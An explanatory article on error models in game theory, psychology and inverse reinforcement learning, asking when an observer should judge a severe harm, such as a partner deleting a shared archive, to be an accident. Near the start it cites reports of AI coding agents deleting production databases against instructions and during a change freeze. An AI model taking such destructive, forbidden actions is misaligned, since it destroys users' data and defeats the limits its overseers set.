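# Was the harm an accident? How stakes-sensitive and stakes-insensitive error models judge other agents' harmful acts

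## What must an observer assume to call a harmful act an accident?

An error model is a rule that gives the probability that an agent takes an action other than its best one. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists use error models to predict what people and machines will do, and to infer what they want from what they did. In some of these models a mistake is equally likely however much the agent loses by it, while in others mistakes become rarer as the loss grows. The difference matters when an observer judges a rare and serious harm, because anyone who calls such a harm an accident assumes, knowingly or not, something about how often a well-meaning agent would cause it by mistake.

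Suppose a photographer shares a storage server with a business partner. The partner looks after the server for eight months without trouble, then deletes the photographer's archive, ten years of work with no second copy. The deletion frees some disk space, which the partner could use. The photographer knows what happened but not why, and has to decide whether to keep sharing the server.

The partner could also be a program. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's whole production database despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on all changes. Its output afterwards included the sentence "This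 was a catastrophic failure on my part". This is weak evidence of an accident, because an agent that had blundered would produce that sentence, but so might an agent that placed no value on the data.

### Benign, indifferent, hostile

The photographer's rival explanations differ in how much the partner counts the photographer's losses against its own gains. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write this as a single number, λ. If Alice makes a decision that affects Bob, her utility is

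u = (Alice's welfare) + λ × (Bob's welfare).

A benign agent has a positive λ. An indifferent agent has a λ of zero, so Bob's welfare drops out of the sum. A hostile agent has a negative λ and will give up something of its own to make Bob worse off.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used hostility in this sense to explain behavior in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players often refuse ungenerous offers, though refusing costs them money. Levine explained these refusals by supposing that some players are altruistic, some selfish and some spiteful, depending on the sign of a coefficient much like λ.

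A single act is seldom enough to determine λ. Qi and colleagues point out that refusing to give someone your coat on a cold night fits any λ from valuing your own warmth slightly more than theirs to wanting them to freeze. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, give an example closer to the photographer's case. Alice does not share her cake with you. She may want you to go hungry, she may like you but like cake more, or she may have wrongly thought you were on a diet. If she thought you were on a diet, her λ may be very high, since her false belief would explain why she didn't share.

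The actor's potential gain helps to separate the explanations. Quillien and colleagues asked people to watch imaginary partners make two choices about hypothetical money and then predict their other choices. One partner took $50 for himself rather than let the participant have $29, then took $10 rather than let the participant have $6. Another took $1 rather than let the participant have $35, then took $59 when the alternative gave the participant nothing. Each partner gained $60 in total and cost the participant $35. Yet a statistically ideal observer would infer that the first partner placed a weight of 0.36 on the participant's welfare and the second a weight of −0.49, and people's predictions closely followed the ideal observer's. Their anger also tracked the inferred weight, even among partners who had cost them the same amount.

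When deciding whom to trust, the photographer should count a harmful act as an accident only if it was an error, meaning an action other than the agent's best one, judged by the agent's own values. In everyday use, "accident" can also mean an unintended side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal account of intention, separates the effects an agent wants from accidental side effects. It counts an outcome as intended if the agent would no longer want to act once that outcome was going to happen anyway. By this test, an indifferent partner who deletes the archive for the disk space does not intend the photographer's loss. If the files were going to be ruined some other way, without freeing the space, the partner would still want to delete them. But the partner has made no error, because deleting the archive was the best action by its own values, and it will do the same the next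 time space runs short.

### What Bayes' rule asks for

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move an observer between two explanations. In the odds form, which Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, set out for any two hypotheses, the photographer's problem reads

P(benign | deletion) / P(hostile | deletion) = [P(benign) / P(hostile)] × [P(deletion | benign) / P(deletion | hostile)].

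The upright bar means "given". The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, or how many times more likely the photographer thought the partner was to be benign than hostile before the deletion. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the deletion is if the partner is benign than if the partner is hostile.

Eight months of good conduct belong in the prior odds that the harm was an accident, but they raise those odds only to the extent that a hostile partner would have done damage sooner. A hostile partner who was waiting for something worth destroying would have behaved just as well until then.

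Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 that the partner is benign, and that a hostile partner with this opportunity would delete the archive half the time. If a benign partner would delete it by mistake on one such afternoon in a hundred, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 50, and the odds after the deletion are still about 2 to 1 that the partner is benign. If a benign partner would do so on only one in ten thousand, the odds are about 50 to 1 that the partner is hostile. The record and the loss are the same in both cases, so the odds differ only because of the assumed chance of a mistake.

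The photographer also cannot avoid the problem by assuming that benign partners never make mistakes. A benign partner's best action is to leave the archive alone, so if benign partners always took their best action, P(deletion | benign) would be zero. The product would then be zero too, and the photographer would have to rule out an accident however long the partner's record of good conduct. To treat an accident as possible, the photographer needs an error model that makes P(deletion | benign) greater than zero.

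Ruling out malice does not establish an accident. The partner may have been indifferent, so the calculation must include that possibility too. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the odds form, extends the method to a list of hypotheses by multiplying each one's prior odds by the probability it gives the evidence. Suppose the photographer had thought an indifferent partner ten times less likely than a benign one, and that an indifferent partner who needed the space would certainly have deleted the archive. Even with a benign error rate of one in a hundred, the odds are now 10 to 1 in favor of "indifferent" over "benign".

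### Working backwards from an act

The probabilities so far have been given without derivation. To derive them, an observer needs some account of how an agent's wants lead to its actions. The usual starting point is the action value, which is how well an agent can expect to do, by its own values, if it takes a given action now and carries on from there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it as the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The partner might leave the archive, move it to another disk or delete it, and each of these actions has a value. The best action is the one with the highest value. If the agent takes any other action by mistake, its expected loss is the difference between that action's value and the highest value.

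Planning means finding the action with the highest value for a given goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by reversing this process and inferring goals from actions. Their example is a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or posted a letter and hurried off to her next errand, or she may just be acting erratically. For each candidate goal, an observer who does inverse planning works out the values that an agent with that goal would assign to actions and converts them into probabilities of acting. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with how plausible each goal was beforehand. The error model determines how values become probabilities. Baker and colleagues assume that agents choose actions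 probabilistically, with a parameter, β, that sets how reliably they choose the best one.

The same method can estimate how much weight an agent gives to someone else's welfare. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues showed 20 adults short animations of a large figure and a small one moving about a maze, and asked what the large one was trying to do. In their model, the large figure's reward could include the small figure's reward multiplied by a number, positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. Some scenes were deliberately ambiguous. In one, the large figure wandered over both of the objects it might have wanted, and hindering stood out as the explanation only when it moved to block the small figure's path.

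Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of this problem. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high score from a given reward function, which scores outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. An early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which rules out accidents. Most later work allows for them. Skalse and Abate call the assumed link between reward and behaviour the "behavioural model" and stress that an algorithm needs one. They also stress that even with the right model, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, since an agent can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

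Some of what an observer believes about mistakes has to come from a source other than the behaviour it is judging. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner who infers an agent's preferences and its error model together from a single stream of behaviour, favouring the simplest joint account, always faces degenerate solutions. In the photographer's case, for example, the observer could conclude that the partner never errs and wanted everything it did, including the deletion, and nothing in the record would contradict this.

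The choice of error model changes verdicts even when nobody gets hurt. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) had people watch an agent in a maze waste a key on the wrong door, which put the red gem it wanted permanently out of reach. People recognised the red gem as its goal as soon as the door opened. A program that allowed only Boltzmann noise, under which deviations from the best action get rarer the worse they are for the agent, shifted towards the yellow gem as the likely goal, because the agent could still reach that one. The program couldn't represent a failure to plan ahead, so it explained the act by inferring a different goal. If an agent lost an archive through a similar blunder, the same misreading would attribute the loss to a motive.

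Mistakes come in two broad kinds. In an execution slip, the agent chooses one action but carries out another. For example, the partner means to delete a folder of temporary files but deletes the archive instead. In a decision error, the agent carries out the action it chose, but the choice was based on a mistaken belief, valuation or plan. For example, the partner deletes the archive on purpose, wrongly thinking that the photographer has a copy at home.

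### Stakes are not harm

The stakes of a possible mistake are how much worse the action was than the best available one, measured by the acting agent's own values. The size of the loss, which the photographer may be tempted to use instead, measures the harm. The two must be kept separate because an error model can only tie the chance of a mistake to how bad the mistake is for the agent who makes it.

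If the freed disk space is worth 1 to the partner and the archive is worth 1,000 to the photographer, deleting the archive is worth 1 − 1,000λ to the partner, compared with leaving it alone. A benign partner with a λ of 0.5 loses 499 by deleting it, so its stakes are 499. An indifferent partner, with a λ of 0, gains 1, and a hostile partner with a λ of −0.1 gains 101. If the archive is worth 2,000 instead, the benign partner's stakes rise to 999 and the hostile partner's gain rises to 201, while the indifferent partner still gains 1.

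An indifferent partner can still delete the archive by mistake. Suppose it has no use for the freed space and the deletion wastes a minute of its time. Deleting is then an error, but the partner loses only that minute, whether the folder held ten photographs or ten thousand. Severe harm to the victim is a large loss for the agent only if the agent cares about the victim.

However, action values include future consequences, so a partner who cares nothing for the photographer may still care a good deal about losing the use of the server or being sued. These consequences affect the partner's own welfare, so they count in its stakes whatever its λ. They may also grow with the harm, since people tend to retaliate harder for bigger losses. An indifferent agent that expects to be held accountable can therefore look rather like a benign one, both in how careful it is and in the mistakes it makes.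 The observer can tell the two apart more easily when the agent expects no consequences.

Once stakes and harm are separated, the severity of the loss gives the photographer reasons both for and against calling the deletion an accident. In the first set of numbers, only a partner with a λ below 0.001 would delete the archive on purpose. If the files had been worth 2 to the photographer instead of 1,000, a partner with any λ below 0.5 would have done so. As the harm gets worse, fewer agents would choose it for an ordinary gain. An observer who thinks most people have at least some regard for others may therefore take severe harm as evidence of an accident, on the grounds that nobody would do such a thing deliberately.

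But the worse the harm, the more a benign partner had to lose and the more reason it had to check before pressing the key, while a hostile partner had more to gain. People seem to infer intent from harm by instinct. According to *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), which formalizes a psychological theory of moral judgment, they treat suffering itself as evidence that someone intended it, even after being told otherwise. Whether severity should count against calling a harm an accident depends a good deal on how benign agents err. If their mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, severity lowers the probability that a benign partner would have deleted the archive. If their mistakes come at a fixed rate, severity doesn't change that probability, and it can affect the verdict only by changing how likely indifferent and hostile partners were to delete the archive.

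## How does each error model tie the chance of a mistake to its cost?

The simplest error model ignores cost. Under epsilon-greedy choice, an agent takes its best action except with a fixed probability ε, when it draws an action at random. If it has k actions and draws from all of them with equal chance,

P(best action) = 1 − ε + ε/k

P(any other given action) = ε/k.

Under this rule, the values of the actions matter only for deciding which one is best. Reinforcement learning programs often use it on purpose, because a program that always took the action it currently rated highest would never find out whether another was better. An observer who uses the same formula to model mistakes treats departures from the best action as errors instead of deliberate exploration.

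Suppose the photographer's partner has an ε of 0.02 and can only leave the archive or delete it. A benign partner deletes it by mistake 1% of the time, whatever the archive is worth. If the partner could instead type any of a thousand commands, only one of which deletes the archive, the chance falls to 1 in 50,000. An observer who uses this model therefore has to decide how many actions were available to the agent, and the model doesn't specify how to count them.

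### Selten's trembling hand

Game theorists became interested in mistakes because of a problem with Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. *Finite games in normal form, part II* (Weibull, 2013) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already occupies. If the first firm stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, each gets 2 if the incumbent concedes and 0 if the incumbent fights. "Stay out, fight" is a Nash equilibrium, since planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff as long as nobody enters. But if the firm did enter, the incumbent would do better to concede.

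Reinhard Selten's answer, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), was to suppose that players sometimes err, so that every part of the game has some chance of being played. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, writes the idea as a formula. A player who means to take action c with probability s(c) actually takes it with probability

(1 − ε) × s(c) + ε × σ(c).

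Here ε is the small chance of what Selten called "momentary insanity", and σ(c) is the chance that an unspecified psychological mechanism then picks c. An equilibrium is perfect if, for at least one choice of trembles, the players would still approach it as ε shrinks to zero. In the entry game, any chance that the entrant comes in by mistake makes conceding the better plan, so "stay out, fight" is not perfect.

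Selten used trembles to work out what rational players should expect of each other, not to describe how people err. In *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, van Damme (1991) quotes his proposal to look at "complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality". Selten put almost no restrictions on the trembles. Epsilon-greedy choice is a special case of his formula, with all of s on the best action and σ spread evenly, but the formula also allows trembles that lead mostly to minor mistakes or mostly to disastrous ones. van Damme attributes the later version, in which all mistakes are equally likely, to Harsanyi and Selten, who named it uniformly perfect equilibrium. Once ε is fixed, the uniform version gives an observer a specific probability of an accident, whereas Selten's original definition guarantees only that the probability is above zero.

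### When a ruinous option changes the outcome

Weibull shows an odd consequence of this freedom by giving the entrant a third option in the entry game. The entrant can damage itself (D), which sharply lowers its payoff whatever the incumbent does. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Incumbent concedes | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Entrant enters (E) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
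| Entrant damages itself (D) | −4, 0 | −4, 1 |

Adding D makes "stay out, fight" a perfect equilibrium again, even though no sensible entrant would choose D. Suppose an entrant that means to stay out mistakenly plays E with probability e and D with probability d. Conceding then earns the incumbent 2e − d more than fighting. The incumbent should therefore fight if D is more than twice as likely as E, and one such pattern of trembles is enough to make the equilibrium perfect.

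Equal trembles would not support the equilibrium with these payoffs, because 2e − d is positive when e and d are equal. They would support it if fighting a self-damaging entrant earned the incumbent 3 instead of 1. The advantage of conceding would then be 2e − 3d, which is negative when the two mistakes are equally likely. An incumbent that believes in equal trembles should then plan to fight, and the entrant should stay out.

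Suppose instead that the incumbent believes mistakes are much rarer when they lower the entrant's payoff more. When the incumbent is going to fight, entering by mistake (E) gives the entrant 1 less than staying out, while D gives it 5 less. If D is less than two-thirds as likely as E, the incumbent should concede, and an entrant that expects this should enter. The payoffs are the same for both incumbents and the entrant almost never errs in either case, so the outcome depends on the relative likelihood of two very rare mistakes.

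Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, defined proper equilibrium, which allows only cost-ranked trembles. For any two actions a and b open to a player,

if a is worse than b, then P(a) ≤ ε × P(b),

and a proper equilibrium is what remains as ε goes to zero. If ε is 0.01 and the incumbent is expected to fight, the entrant plays E at most a hundredth as often as it stays out, and D at most a hundredth as often as E. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, but "stay out, fight" is perfect without being proper, with either set of payoffs.

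Myerson's condition uses only the ranking of the actions, so the limit on D would be the same if the entrant lost 5 million from it instead of 5. If an agent has just two actions, the condition requires only that the worse one have at most ε times the probability of the better one, whatever the stakes. Proper equilibrium therefore implies that, among the mistakes an agent could make on one occasion, the worse ones are much rarer, but not that the partner is less likely to delete a large archive than a small one.

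A ranking of mistakes can also mislead an observer when the surprising act was not a mistake. In an example from van Damme, player 1 can take a certain payoff of 2 or go on to a second game with player 2. In that game, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1 if they settle on player 1's favourite outcome. The payoffs are reversed if they settle on player 2's favourite, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In one proper equilibrium, player 1 takes the 2 because player 2 would hold out for player 2's favourite. If player 1 unexpectedly goes on, the mistake that loses player 1 the least is to go on and then give in, which still earns 1, so player 2 can hold out as planned. But a player who gives up a certain 2 can gain only by aiming for the 3. Van Damme argues that player 2 should look for a purpose behind the move before treating it as an error.

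### Paying for a steady hand

Myerson ranked mistakes on the grounds that players try harder to avoid those that would lower their payoffs more. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000) models this effort by having each player choose both a strategy and a mistake probability, ε. With probability 1 − ε the player carries out the strategy, and otherwise a fixed distribution of slips determines the action. Keeping the mistake probability down to ε reduces the player's payoff by δ × v(ε). Because v rises without limit as ε approaches zero, players always leave some chance of a mistake.

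Let l be the player's average loss when a slip occurs. The player takes more care until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which happens when

−v′(ε) = l/δ.

The left side is the extra cost of reducing ε slightly further. It grows as ε shrinks, so a larger loss leads the player to choose a smaller ε. For one cost function that van Damme and Weibull use, v(ε) = ε − ln ε, the solution is ε = 1/(1 + l/δ).

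In the case of the photographer's partner, suppose that δ is 1 and that a slip is equally likely to leave the archive intact or delete it. The average loss from a slip is then half the stakes, and half the slips do no damage, so the chance of a mistaken deletion is 1/(2 + stakes). The benign partner described earlier, with stakes of 499, would delete the archive by mistake once in 501 occasions. Doubling the archive's value raises the stakes to 999 and lowers the rate to one in 1,001. Mistakes get rarer as the stakes rise, but only about in proportion. A different cost function would give a faster or slower decline, so the argument from effort shows that the chance of a mistake falls as the stakes rise, but not how fast.

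The agent's care depends on the loss it expects, which can be much smaller than the loss it causes. Van Damme and Weibull give an example in which one player's mistake does damage only if the other player errs at the same moment. As care becomes easier, the second player's chance of erring falls toward zero. The first player then expects to lose almost nothing by being careless, and keeps making its own mistake in a sizeable share of plays however easy care becomes. A partner who is nearly sure that a second copy exists is in much the same position. Its expected loss from deleting the archive is small, so it takes little care, but the photographer loses everything if the partner is wrong about the copy.

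Van Damme and Weibull built the model to settle a dispute about conventions. Earlier economists had shown that if players mostly copy what works but sometimes err at random, one of two competing conventions prevails in the long run. Bergin and Lipman objected that either convention could prevail if the rate of mistakes could vary freely between them. Van Damme and Weibull replied that mistake rates do not vary freely when players choose how much effort to put into avoiding mistakes. Under mild conditions on how much effort this takes, the rates all shrink at the same pace as avoiding mistakes gets easier, and the earlier predictions still hold.

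The same result separates their model from Myerson's, in which the mistake that is worse for the agent must become vanishingly rare compared with the other. In the formula above, care lowers the chance of any slip, but the fixed distribution of slips determines which one occurs. If that distribution is even, an entrant that loses control is as likely to damage itself as to enter. The effort that care takes explains why an agent errs less when more is at stake, but it doesn't support Myerson's ranking of the mistakes within a single choice.

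Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A Strategic Foundation for Proper Equilibrium*, make this gap their main objection to the concept. They accept that proper equilibrium picks out sensible outcomes in many well-known games, but argue that the theory does not justify its central assumption, that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones. The definition imposes this ranking on the players, who do nothing to bring it about. They add that control costs do not justify the assumption either, as van Damme (1991) had already shown.

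Kleppe and colleagues propose replacing mistakes with obstacles. Each action has the same small chance of being unavailable when the player tries to take it. A player who knows this will prepare a second choice in case the first is blocked, a third in case both are, and so on. If the chance of a block is 1%, an entrant that expects a fight will stay out 99% of the time, enter 0.99% of the time and damage itself about 0.01% of the time. The ranking now follows from the entrant's own interests, because no entrant would rank damaging itself above entering as a backup. Kleppe and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this kind is proper, and that the two concepts are equivalent with two players, but theirs can be stricter with three or more.

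This is a good answer to the objection that the ranking is arbitrary, but it makes the theory less useful to someone trying to recognise an accident. An entrant whose first two options are blocked makes no error when it takes the third, since that is the best action left. The factor between one action and the next is also 1% whether the next action is slightly worse or disastrous, so the size of the loss still doesn't matter.

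### Boltzmann choice

In Boltzmann choice, also called logit or softmax choice, the size of the loss matters as well as the ranking. If Q(a) is the value of action a to the agent,

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. When there are only two actions, this reduces to

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × stakes)).

With β at 1, each extra unit of stakes divides the odds of an error by about 2.7. The same rule applies to different mistakes within one choice and to the same mistake on different occasions. In the entry game, D is always at least 4 worse for the entrant than E, so at a β of 1, D is at most 2% as likely as E, and the incumbent should concede with either set of payoffs. The value of β depends on the unit used to measure the stakes. Measuring losses in cents instead of dollars makes the numbers a hundred times larger, so β has to be a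 hundred times smaller to describe the same agent.

In the 1950s, psychologists and statisticians were using versions of the rule to predict which of two things a person would prefer. Chess ratings use a similar idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought the rule into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In their model, players choose better strategies more often, but not always the best one, and expect other players to do the same. An equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that fits those expectations. As the errors shrink, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium, and in almost all games it selects just one. McKelvey and Palfrey kept the errors at a realistic size, estimated from laboratory data, whereas Selten and Myerson had used vanishing errors to decide what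 rational players should do.

Logit belongs to a larger family of error models, which *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) defines by four conditions. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, the chances must change smoothly with the payoffs, an action must become likelier when its own payoff rises, and better actions must be likelier than worse ones. Epsilon-greedy choice fails the second and third, because an action's probability stays the same as its payoff rises until it overtakes the best action, and then jumps. Noisy choice needs some restriction of this kind to predict much. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a simultaneous-move game.

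Several accounts of error lead to the logit form. In one, the agent sees each action's value with some random error added and picks whichever looks best. A small misjudgment can reverse a narrow difference but not a wide one, so costly mistakes are rare even if the agent takes no special care over them. When the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices are exactly logit. Another account is based on effort. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) identifies a cost of control under which a careful agent's choices follow the same formula. These accounts can have different implications for a severe accident. In the first, large stakes protect the photographer because the right action is easy to see, and in the second because the partner has reason to concentrate.

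### What maximum entropy justifies

Boltzmann choice is a common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a robot can use it to interpret nearly anything a person does around it. A person who demonstrates a task has chosen one path from all those they could have shown, and a person who switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. In each case the robot can infer the person's reward function from the choice, using the Boltzmann formula as its error model.

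Since the person never lists the options, the robot has to guess what they were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. The number of options can greatly change the predicted error rate. If β is 1 and the only wrong action is worse than the right one by 10, an agent errs about once in 22,000 choices. With a thousand such wrong actions, it takes one of them about 4% of the time, though any particular one is about as rare as before.

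Jeon and colleagues also offer a justification for the formula, which concerns what an observer should assume and not how the agent's mind works. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent is good but imperfect, and that its choices fall short of the best possible value by some average amount, s. Many sets of probabilities fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out of them, on the grounds that any other would build in information the observer doesn't have. Entropy, the measure of spread, is −Σ p(a) × ln p(a). Maximising it while holding the average value fixed, and requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives for every action

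ln p(a) = β × Q(a) + constant,

and taking exponentials of both sides gives the Boltzmann formula. The observer does not choose β separately, since only one value of it produces the average shortfall s. A shortfall of zero corresponds to an infinite β, and the shortfall of an agent that chooses at random corresponds to a β of zero.

The derivation covers one set of options at a time, which seriously limits its use for judging severe harms. In a choice between two actions, the average shortfall is the error probability multiplied by the stakes. If an agent tolerates an average shortfall of 0.1, it errs 10% of the time when the stakes are 1 and 0.5% of the time when they are 20. Both error rates fit the Boltzmann formula, but with different values of β, about 2.2 and 0.26 respectively. An observer who kept β at 2.2 would put the chance of an error at stakes of 20 below one in a billion billion.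 So maximum entropy does not establish that errors become exponentially rarer as stakes rise from one occasion to another. That conclusion also requires β to stay the same, and the principle gives no reason to expect that.

### Errors that never disappear

Some mistakes seem to have nothing to do with how the options compare. A person looks away, or hits the wrong key. Adding a lapse rate to Boltzmann choice allows for them. With probability ε the agent responds at random, and the rest of the time it follows the Boltzmann rule, so in a choice between two actions

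P(error) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(β × stakes)) + ε/2.

However large the stakes, the error probability never falls below ε/2.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an early and influential use of this mixture in AI. Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing human contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which behaviour was better. A second program learned to predict the answers by assigning a reward to each clip. For these predictions, they combined the Boltzmann formula with a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random. They reasoned that human raters have a constant probability of error, which does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. Since half of all random answers to a two-way question are right, the error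 rate in their model could not fall below 5%.

The floor limits how much one bad answer can distort what the program learns. Training penalises the program by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer it received. If it rates one clip 20 units above the other and the contractor picks the worse one, the penalty is about 20 under the pure Boltzmann formula and about 3 with the floor. Without the floor, training would push the program strongly to change its reward estimates to fit a slip.

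The table gives the probability of an error in a two-action choice under three of the models, with β = 1 and ε = 0.02.

| Stakes | Epsilon-greedy | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 26.9% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.67% | 1.66% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.0045% (1 in 22,000) | 1.004% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.0000002% (1 in 485 million) | 1.000% |

At low stakes, the Boltzmann agent makes far more mistakes than the epsilon-greedy agent. Their error rates are equal at stakes of about 4.6, and above that the Boltzmann agent's rate quickly falls well below the other's. The mixture behaves like Boltzmann choice at low stakes and like epsilon-greedy choice at high stakes. By stakes of 10, more than 99% of its errors are lapses, so its predicted rate of high-stakes mistakes depends almost entirely on ε. An observer could study thousands of the agent's everyday choices, estimate β precisely,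 and still know very little about how often it makes high-stakes mistakes.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds both kinds of error into simulated teachers for testing programs that learn from preferences. One teacher follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. Another always knows which clip is better but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, however large the difference. That is twice the error rate of the raters Christiano and colleagues assumed, who answer at random 10% of the time and so are wrong 5% of the time. An observer who borrows a 10% lapse rate from someone else's work therefore needs to check whether it refers to reversed or random answers.

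The floor that Christiano and colleagues assumed is also weaker support for stakes-insensitive error than it may appear. The difference in reward between two clips measures how much better one behaviour is at the task, not how much the contractor loses by clicking on the wrong one. That loss was presumably very small and about the same for every pair. A constant error rate under those conditions is compatible with a person who would be much more careful if they had more to lose from a wrong click.

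## What verdict does each model give on a single severe harm?

Suppose the photographer's partner can either leave the archive alone, which is worth zero to the partner, or delete it, which costs the photographer H. A benign partner (λ = 1) minds this loss as much as the photographer does, so it also loses H. A hostile partner (λ = −1) gains H. For now, neither has any use for the disk space. Before the deletion, the photographer thought the partner was 99% likely to be benign and 1% likely to be hostile. The examples below use ε = 0.02 and β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

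Hostile partners make mistakes too. Their mistake is to leave the archive alone, which costs them as much as deleting it costs a benign partner. If a benign partner deletes the archive by mistake with probability p, a hostile partner therefore fails to delete it with the same probability, and the likelihood ratio in favour of "hostile" is

P(deletion | hostile) / P(deletion | benign) = (1 − p) / p.

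The error models disagree about the verdict only because they give different values of p.

### Benign or hostile

Under epsilon-greedy choice, p is 1% at every H. Out of 10,000 partners like this one, 9,900 are benign, and 99 of those delete the archive by mistake. The other 100 are hostile, and 99 of them delete it. The probability that a partner who deleted the archive is hostile is therefore 50%, whether the archive held one picture or a life's work. The split is exactly even only because the likelihood ratio of 99 cancels the prior odds of 1 to 99. But an error rate can mislead on its own, since half of all deletions here are accidents even though benign partners make this mistake only 1% of the time.

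The program in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) judges its partners in nearly this way. It plays games in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to increase another's by more, and it values other players' payoffs in proportion to its belief that they are cooperators like itself. After each move, it updates its beliefs about whether the other player is selfish, altruistic or a fellow cooperator. For each type, it assigns the intended action a probability of 1 − ε and every other action a probability of ε divided by the number of actions. It therefore treats an altruist as just as likely to withhold a gift worth 7 by mistake as a gift worth 3. This assumption is correct in the simulation, where mistakes are random actions that replace the intended one at a fixed rate, but the photographer has no guarantee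 that the partner's mistakes work the same way.

Under Boltzmann choice, p is 1/(1 + exp(H)) and the likelihood ratio simplifies to exp(H), so each extra unit of harm multiplies the odds of hostility by about 2.7. When H is 1, about 2,660 of the 9,900 benign partners delete the archive by mistake, compared with 73 of the 100 hostile ones, so the probability that a partner who deletes it is hostile is 2.7%. When H is 5, 66 benign partners and 99 hostile ones delete it, and the probability is 60%. When H is 10, we expect fewer than one of the 9,900 benign partners to delete it, and the probability is 99.6%.

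The two models agree at an H of about 4.6, where they give the same error rate. Below that point Boltzmann choice is the more lenient model, and above it the harsher one. The crossing point does not depend on how suspicious the photographer was beforehand, since both models start from the same prior odds. It does depend on the parameters. In general it lies at

H = ln((2 − ε)/ε) / β,

so halving β moves it to about 9.2, and reducing ε to 0.002 moves it to about 6.9.

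As H rises from 5 to 10, the chance that a hostile partner deletes the archive rises only from 99.3% to almost 100%, while the chance that a benign partner does so falls from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 22,000. Nearly all of the extra suspicion therefore comes from the belief that benign partners become more careful. A photographer who doubts that they take that much more care has little reason to accept the 99.6% figure.

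Boltzmann choice is nonetheless a common default. Skalse and Abate report that most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent behaves optimally, that it follows the Boltzmann rule, or that it maximises "causal entropy", a related form of noisy planning. Assuming optimal behaviour rules out accidents altogether, and the Boltzmann rule treats a severe harm as unlikely to be an accident. In a single choice with nothing to plan for afterwards, the causal-entropy rule reduces to the Boltzmann formula, so it gives the same verdict.

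### How a lapse rate limits suspicion

A lapse rate changes the verdict on severe harms but hardly affects the verdict on small ones. With a lapse rate of 2%, the probability of hostility is as follows.

| H | Epsilon-greedy | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 37% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| 20 | 50% | 99.99998% | 50% |

Because p never falls below ε/2, or 1%, the likelihood ratio never exceeds (2 − ε)/ε, or 99. When H reaches 7, the probability of hostility is already 48%, and greater harm can add at most about two percentage points. However bad the loss, a photographer who assumes this lapse rate and starts with a 1% suspicion of hostility can't conclude that hostility is more likely than not without other evidence.

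DNA evidence has a similar limit. If two unrelated people match by coincidence once in a billion comparisons, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000, a reported match multiplies the odds that the samples came from the same person by about 10,000. Making coincidental matches rarer would barely strengthen the evidence, because laboratory errors already cause nearly all the false matches.

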